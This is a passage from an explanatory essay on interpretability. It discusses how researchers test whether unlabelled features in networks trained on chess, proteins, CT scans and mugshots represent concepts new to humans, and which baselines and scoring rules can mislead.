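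- *Nearby negatives* follow the best move too, but a later mistake throws the advantage away.

A language model receives four positive and four negative positions. The test uses eight new positions from each group, and a motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies. In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the best move and false after the weaker one. But the pawn is still on d6 after the later mistake, so the motif explains little about why White was better and gets a low score.

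The same work introduces BinProp, a method that finds motifs before using the test positions. A language model proposes a motif, and a program checks how much more often it is true in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The program rejects motifs that mostly repeat a better one. After 100 rounds, BinProp explains a move with the three motifs that best combine a large overall difference between winning and losing positions with a good fit to the positions at hand.

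| Language model | Score when asked directly | Score with BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Average of eight models | 7.9% | 23.5% |

BinProp improved the score for every model. It also found useful motifs beyond chess, in Go, draughts and shogi, without extra tuning. But a motif that separates good positions from bad ones in Go may still be an idea that every professional knows.

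Human judges gave the scores weaker support. Fifteen titled chess players compared pairs of explanations and preferred BinProp's 59.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%). They chose the higher-scoring explanation 60.8% of the time. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time, so people's judgments of explanations aren't very consistent either.

BinProp tests whether motifs separate good positions from bad ones, not whether they match the engine's reasoning. A test for feature labels could use the same design but sort positions by the feature's activation instead of by advantage. Positives would be positions that activate the feature, and nearby negatives would be almost identical positions that don't. The label "pawn ending" would fail once the nearby negatives included pawn endings without a zugzwang.

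### What a poor score can mean

Failing to find a description that predicts a feature is weak evidence that the feature stands for a new concept, as the results for BinProp show. Fable 5 scored 3.1% and 29.6% on the same positions, depending only on how it found its motifs. The low score can't have been due to chess ideas that people lack, because the ideas in those positions didn't change.

The explainer may be bad at explaining. OpenAI found that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and that humans still did better than GPT-4. Choosing among explanations is a separate skill. In BinProp, the average score rose to 66% when the researchers used the test answers to pick the best of the selected motifs from all eight models. That figure is partly inflated, because some motifs picked this way will have scored well by luck, but it suggests that better explanations were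 often available.

The scoring rule can also produce low numbers. Random guesses would be right about half the time in each group of eight positions, and the lowest of three such accuracies averages about 35%. That is higher than any model's score with BinProp, though random guesses aren't better explanations. Real motifs can score lower because positions in the same group are similar, so a motif that is wrong about one is often wrong about all of them and gets zero. A score of 30% therefore can't be read as "30% understood", and researchers need to know what a useless description would score.

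A feature may also be hard to describe because it is a mixture, or because it is an artefact with nothing to describe. Even a good score doesn't guarantee a single idea. In Fable 5's set, 19 of the 20 motifs combined several ideas. One of them can be true because of a profitable capture in one position and an attack on the king in another. GLM-5.2 produced a motif that counts material only in a block of squares in the middle of the board, from c3 to f6. Chess players have no name for this, but they could understand it, because it is an odd use of piece values.

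### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues think researchers should coin new words for features instead of forcing familiar names onto them. For the sentiment neuron, they suggest *sentiment* with a small M, for "machine". It refers to whatever the unit detects and reminds readers that nobody knows exactly what that is. People can combine the new word with others, as they do with "house" in "houseboat", and will keep using it only if they find it useful in many situations.

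Researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good response, so that researchers could ask for such responses and study them. Researchers can test the meaning of such a word before anyone can define it, by checking whether the word changes the answers as expected.

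Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful because long descriptions make communication clumsy. They are replying to the objection that existing words are enough, since they can always be combined into a longer description. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one.

This is a good argument for new words, but it doesn't help researchers detect new concepts. Everyone already understands houses, so a concept can need a short name without being new. New words can also cause the opposite bias. If a researcher gave AlphaZero's knight detector an exotic name, readers might expect something stranger than a knight. A neutral label such as "feature 2041" avoids familiar associations without suggesting that the feature is alien.

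### Can a claim of novelty be wrong?

Schut and colleagues fairly point out that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, so critics shouldn't dismiss a concept because its description sounds ordinary. But defenders of a novelty claim could also use this point to deflect all criticism. They can blame the words if the description sounds familiar, or say that's to be expected of a new concept if nobody can describe it.

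Researchers can avoid reading human categories into features by judging descriptions by what they predict, not by how they sound. A researcher might claim that no rule combining up to four of McGrath and colleagues' 116 concepts will correctly classify more than 80% of a set of held-out positions, where half activate the feature and half are near misses. One rule that scores above 80% would refute the claim. The researcher has to fix the list of concepts, the maximum rule length and the accuracy threshold in advance. Otherwise, someone defending the claim could respond to a rule that gets 85% right by saying that the new idea is in the other 15%.

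Failing to find such a rule wouldn't prove that a feature is new to humans, because noise wouldn't fit one either. A claim of novelty also needs a positive prediction, such as that students who learn from some of the feature's examples will do better on the rest than students who learn from a random vector's examples. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. A claim with such a prediction could be both, since another team could repeat the test with a new dictionary or a second network.

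Critics need to meet the same standard. Calling the concept in the bishop puzzle a mixture of space and recapture rules nothing out until someone specifies how much space, what kind of recapture and how the two combine. The resulting rule should distinguish AlphaZero's prototypes from similar positions where the plan doesn't work.

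## Checking unlabelled features in biology, medicine and social science

Chess players record nearly every serious game, but there is no comparable record of what biologists, doctors or lawyers know. Researchers who find an unlabelled feature in a network trained on proteins, scans or photographs have to use other baselines, such as annotation databases, published papers, lists of known predictors and surveys of people in the field. They do have the advantage that they can test a feature against events that don't depend on the network, such as whether a patient develops liver cancer.

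### How the baselines err

An annotation database contains only what somebody has studied and entered. To identify a motif, a short pattern that gives part of a protein its function, biologists have to find regions with the same function and then align them to see what they share. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, this process is so slow that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database held only about 350 curated motifs in 2025.

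Any of the baselines can be wrong in either direction:

| Baseline | A known idea can look new because | A new idea can look known because |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation database | curators haven't entered it | a broad label covers a narrower pattern that nobody has noticed |
| Published papers | nobody wrote it up, or the search missed it | a paper reported it on weak evidence |
| List of known predictors | the list is short, or measures its items badly | something on the list happens to occur with it |
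| Survey of practitioners | they use the idea but can't put it into words | it seems obvious once somebody has said it |

For the first three, the errors in the middle column, which make researchers too quick to call an idea new, are probably more common because leaving something out takes no effort. A survey can err in either direction, depending on whether it asks practitioners to list what they know or shows them the idea and asks if they already knew it.

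### Protein features without a label

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns from many of these chains by predicting amino acids that have been left out. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of a small model called ESM-2, with 10,240 features per layer. They compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein records.

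The comparison uses precision and recall, combined into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If recall counts every annotated amino acid, it penalises features that are narrower than the label. For example, one feature responds to just two positions in a tyrosine recombinase domain, a type of protein region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.011, so its F1 score is about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall as the share of domains in which the feature is active at one or more positions, which raises both its recall and its F1 to 1.

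A feature counted as matched if its F1 was above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and on another 25,000. The change in the recall rule turns the recombinase feature from unmatched into a perfect match. That match is reasonable if the feature only detects the domain, but it could hide a new distinction within the domain. Three other features respond to slightly different parts of the binding site in kinases, a family of enzymes, and one broad label could cover all three.

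In the best layer, 2,548 features matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 individual neurons in any layer. Across the layers, fewer than 20% of features matched. The unmatched features do not necessarily represent unknown biology, because random networks produce unmatched features too. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's parameters and repeated the procedure, none of the resulting features matched a biological annotation, although hundreds responded to a particular amino acid.

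Some unmatched features represent things biologists can already name. One responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a known structure that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. Simon and Zou also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 randomly chosen features and use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. Since Claude wrote the descriptions from existing protein records, many of the unmatched features probably follow familiar categories. But the test only covered how strongly a feature responded to a whole protein, so a description could score well by naming the right protein family without identifying what the feature detects in those proteins.

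Swiss-Prot can also lack an entry for a property that it does cover. Feature 939 responds to one amino acid in the Nudix box, a known motif. Swiss-Prot listed a Nudix box for all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature. Scoring against Swiss-Prot counts that protein as a false positive, but another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in it, so the Swiss-Prot entry is almost certainly incomplete. Simon and Zou found a similar gap for the peptidase S1 domain. A third feature's activations suggest where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but nobody has confirmed those sites yet.

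In each case the feature suggests a possible new *fact*, that a certain protein has a certain property, but biologists already had the concept. The unmatched features are better treated as leads. For example, some features help predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *PLM-eXplain* is closer to regression on known concepts, and splits a protein model's activations into a part that represents known attributes and a remainder.

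### New associations and new concepts in clinical data

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, looked for unlabelled features in the records of 41,628 patients who had a CT scan of the abdomen. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of each of three networks, one for the scans, one for the radiologists' written reports and one for laboratory results. The autoencoders produced 4,285 features, each with a code that starts with I for images, R for reports or L for laboratory results.

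They then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses that patients first received one to four years after the scan. They measured each association as an odds ratio per standard deviation increase in the feature's activation. An odds ratio of 1.5, for example, would raise a risk of 10% to about 14%. With 604,185 pairs of features and diagnoses, many would look related by chance, so the researchers required p ≤ 0.05/604,185, or about 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. This left 4,463 associations across 397 features.

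Of these associations, 69.3% were replicated in other patients at the same hospital and 74.3% at a second hospital. These replications are more convincing than the tiny p-values, which were calculated as if several scans of one patient came from different people.

To name the features, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 20 patients who strongly activated a feature with 20 who didn't and wrote a one-sentence description. It then used the description to sort a shuffled set of 40 other patients. Holland and colleagues called a feature interpretable if the model sorted at least 75% correctly. Among the features that had passed the association test, 88.6% of those from reports and 52.5% of those from images met this standard.

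The descriptions of image features were based on radiologists' reports, so a feature could fail because radiologists don't consistently write down what it responds to. Feature I76 failed, but when radiologists looked at the scans themselves, they saw loops of bowel that were severely distended and full of fluid. The reports had left out something radiologists already knew, much as chess game records can leave out zugzwang.

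The naming test says something about whether a *concept* is familiar, while a separate search of the literature says something about whether an *association* is. These can come apart:

| Feature | Is the concept familiar? | What the feature predicts |
|---|---|---|
| R85, a scarred liver with swollen veins | yes | liver cancer, a well-known complication |
| I65, an enlarged spleen | yes | a type of heart failure for which it wasn't among the published markers tested |
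| I76, a distended bowel | yes, once radiologists looked | sepsis, which earlier studies had linked to bowel obstruction |
| I87, a pattern around the liver | not yet clear | 96 of the 141 diagnoses |

The literature search covered 21 diagnoses and 342,647 papers, but the baseline contained only 411 markers from 293 studies. An AI agent kept only papers from leading journals or with at least 50 citations, and the researchers could test a marker only if they could calculate it from their own data. An association missing from the baseline could still be in a less-cited paper, or be common knowledge among specialists who never thought it worth publishing.

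Published markers can be unreliable too. Only 28.2% of them held up in the held-out patients. Holland and colleagues also took the ten strongest published markers for each diagnosis, and 41.2% of those held up, compared with 64.8% of the ten chosen Glyph features. Some of the published associations may be wrong, and others may not apply to people who are ill enough to need an abdominal scan.

Adding the ten Glyph features to the published markers raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who later got the diagnosis than to one who didn't, so adding the features let the model rank about 25 more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly. The improvement varied a lot, and there was none for dementia.

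Features can improve a prediction without representing a new concept. For the type of heart failure in the table, the features that weren't among the published markers included an enlarged spleen, impaired bile flow and low blood cell counts, which all have ordinary medical names. A feature can also improve a prediction by measuring something familiar more precisely. A report might record only that an artery is calcified, while the strength of an image feature could reflect how much calcium there is.

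I87 is the best candidate for a new concept. Its 96 associations cover all 11 groups of diseases, and 93 of them held up at the second hospital. Holland and colleagues masked small blocks in 15 scans and found that the feature depended mainly on the liver, the spleen, the duodenum and nearby veins. I87 is more common in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but this doesn't explain all of its associations. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, smoking and other factors, including up to ten other Glyph features, 52 of the 96 associations remained. They suggest that the network may have learned a pattern that nobody had recognised.

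The adjustment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. It left out any feature whose correlation with I87 was 0.35 or higher, to avoid adjusting for a consequence of the pattern or for the same pattern under another code. It also never adjusted features from the images for features from the reports. The adjustment therefore did little to test whether the known findings that most resemble I87 could account for it. Automatic adjustment can miss such explanations. The link between an enlarged spleen and liver cancer survived it but weakened when the researchers adjusted specifically for scarring of the liver.

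They also checked I87 by comparing patients with and without liver scarring, gallbladder surgery and several other conditions. Its associations persisted, though not equally in every group. I87 therefore seems to carry information about risk beyond those findings, but it could still be a mixture of ordinary signs of illness. Researchers could test for this by trying to predict I87's activation from known findings. They could also show radiologists scans with high I87 activation alongside similar scans without it, and ask how they differ.

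### Judges and mugshots

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whom to jail before trial. They trained a network on 22,696 cases to predict the decision from the defendant's mugshot alone. On 9,604 other cases, its AUC was 0.625. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of its predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

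The network might only have rediscovered what people already knew about faces. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a list of known predictors: gender, age, race, skin tone and four impressions from earlier psychology research (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness). Predictions from the list alone had an AUC of 0.586. Adding the network's prediction raised it to 0.633, so the network had picked up something that wasn't on the list.

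A list of known predictors is never complete, so the researchers also showed people pairs of mugshots, asked them to guess which defendant the judge had jailed, and paid them a little for each correct answer. A guess can draw on anything a person notices, including things they couldn't put into words. People were right only 51.4% of the time, and adding their guesses to the known predictors hardly reduced the network's contribution.

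This control probably somewhat overstates how much of what the network learned is new to people. The two defendants in each pair had the same gender and race and were about the same age, so people couldn't use those cues, which were available to the network. The people guessing were online workers, who may know little about courts. Their guesses are also noisy, so including them in a regression can't fully control for what people know.

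To find out what the network had detected, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained an image generator on the mugshots, because two real faces differ in too many ways for a comparison to be useful. They used the generator to alter a face gradually, keeping it realistic, until the network's prediction changed. In one example, the predicted chance of jail rose from 13% to 41%. They then showed 54 people 50 pairs of these images each, asked which person would be jailed, and told them the right answer after each guess. Accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what the difference was, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

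People can see patterns that aren't there, so 343 other people rated grooming in 32,881 real mugshots. Better-groomed defendants did have lower predicted chances of jail, and judges jailed the best-groomed quarter 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. The researchers then trained a new network on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming, so it couldn't use grooming to tell them apart, and repeated the process. This time people named a heavier or rounder face, which was also associated with a lower chance of jail.

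The researchers had first tried the procedure on age, a feature everyone knows. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of the descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. The chess novelty score lacks this kind of check with a known concept, although the check tests whether people can name a feature, not whether the feature is new.

Ludwig and Mullainathan report that both findings were new to practitioners at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. The strength of this evidence depends on what a survey asks, because a lawyer might never list grooming among the reasons people go to jail but still tell a client to tidy up before a hearing. These practitioners also don't make the decisions themselves, and a judge might give a different answer.

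Neither finding is a new concept, since people already know what a well-groomed person looks like. The association with judges' decisions seems to be new. The procedure can't produce a new concept, because a feature only counts once people have named it. Ludwig and Mullainathan say this, and give gravity and probability as examples of concepts it could not have found. Grooming and all the known predictors together, including the human guesses, explain only about 24% of the variation in the network's predictions. Much of the rest may be noise, but it would also include any concept that people lack.

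### How this compares with chess

The novelty score has no direct counterpart in biology or medicine, because there are no separate human and machine sets of proteins or diseases to compare. Researchers can only check a feature against lists of what people have written down, and its absence from a list is weak evidence that it is new. Biologists are much more likely to know a protein motif that is missing from a database of 350 entries than chess players are to know a pattern that never occurs in millions of games.

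The chess study had a weaker standard of truth, however, because Schut and colleagues scored grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's preferences. Glyph's features, by contrast, had to predict diagnoses that doctors made years later, at hospitals whose data had not been used to find the features. For the mugshots, Ludwig and Mullainathan ran an experiment in which people acted as the judge and saw randomly altered faces. Participants were more likely to jail the less well-groomed versions, which suggests that grooming can itself influence such decisions.

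These tests show that an association is real, but not that it is new. For example, the link between a scarred liver and liver cancer held up in every group of patients that Holland and colleagues examined, but doctors have long known about it.

The mugshot study's teaching examples also isolated the feature better than those used with the grandmasters. Its participants learned from pairs of faces that were as alike as possible apart from the predicted chance of jail, while the grandmasters studied positions that differed in many ways. Chess lessons could similarly pair each position with a nearly identical one in which AlphaZero's plan fails.

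### The objection that a feature describes only the model

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that interpretability research explains the model rather than the world. A network can make accurate predictions without representing the mechanism behind them. They accept that features from protein models often match known biology, but point to failures elsewhere. In networks trained on the gene activity of single cells, attention patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. Another team trained networks that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, but probes found no sign that the networks had learned Newton's mechanics. Posner and colleagues conclude that researchers need to build networks around reusable mechanisms from the start, because no method can extract a mechanism that the network never learned.

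*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (Kendiukhov, 2026) partly answers this using scGPT, one of those single-cell networks. Blood cells develop from stem cells along branching paths, and Kendiukhov found a compact version of this tree inside scGPT. Kendiukhov then turned it into a stand-alone program and tested it on 564,253 cells that were not used to build it. When the program put cells in order of development, its rank correlation with the known order, ignoring direction, was 0.439, compared with 0.331 for the best of the established methods. Other methods did better at some tasks, such as sorting cells into exact stages.

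The structure inside scGPT therefore describes real cells and not just the network. But Kendiukhov used the textbook tree to train part of the program, so this isn't evidence of an idea that biologists lacked. Kendiukhov also cites an earlier analysis of scGPT and a similar network. It found more than 107,000 interpretable features, but only 6.2% of the transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) had effects specific to the genes they control. The objection is therefore still strong for claims about causes.

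This objection has less force against claims about patterns. I87 could be a real sign of disease even if the network contains no model of how the disease works. Doctors often use a sign long before anyone can explain it. But a pattern may reflect hospital practice more than illness. Holland and colleagues found a laboratory feature for irregular intervals between heartbeats, and suggest that it may predict heart disease because doctors order the test when they already suspect a problem. Data from more hospitals wouldn't reveal this if doctors everywhere order the test for the same reason.

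An experiment can often show whether a feature reflects real biology when the network alone can't. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes features linked to how much heat a nanobody, a small antibody fragment, can withstand. Some pick out amino acids that biologists already knew to be stabilising, and others pick out amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising. A laboratory could replace one of the unfamiliar amino acids and measure the temperature at which the protein unfolds. If that temperature fell, the amino acid would matter to the protein itself, although biologists might already know the reason well.
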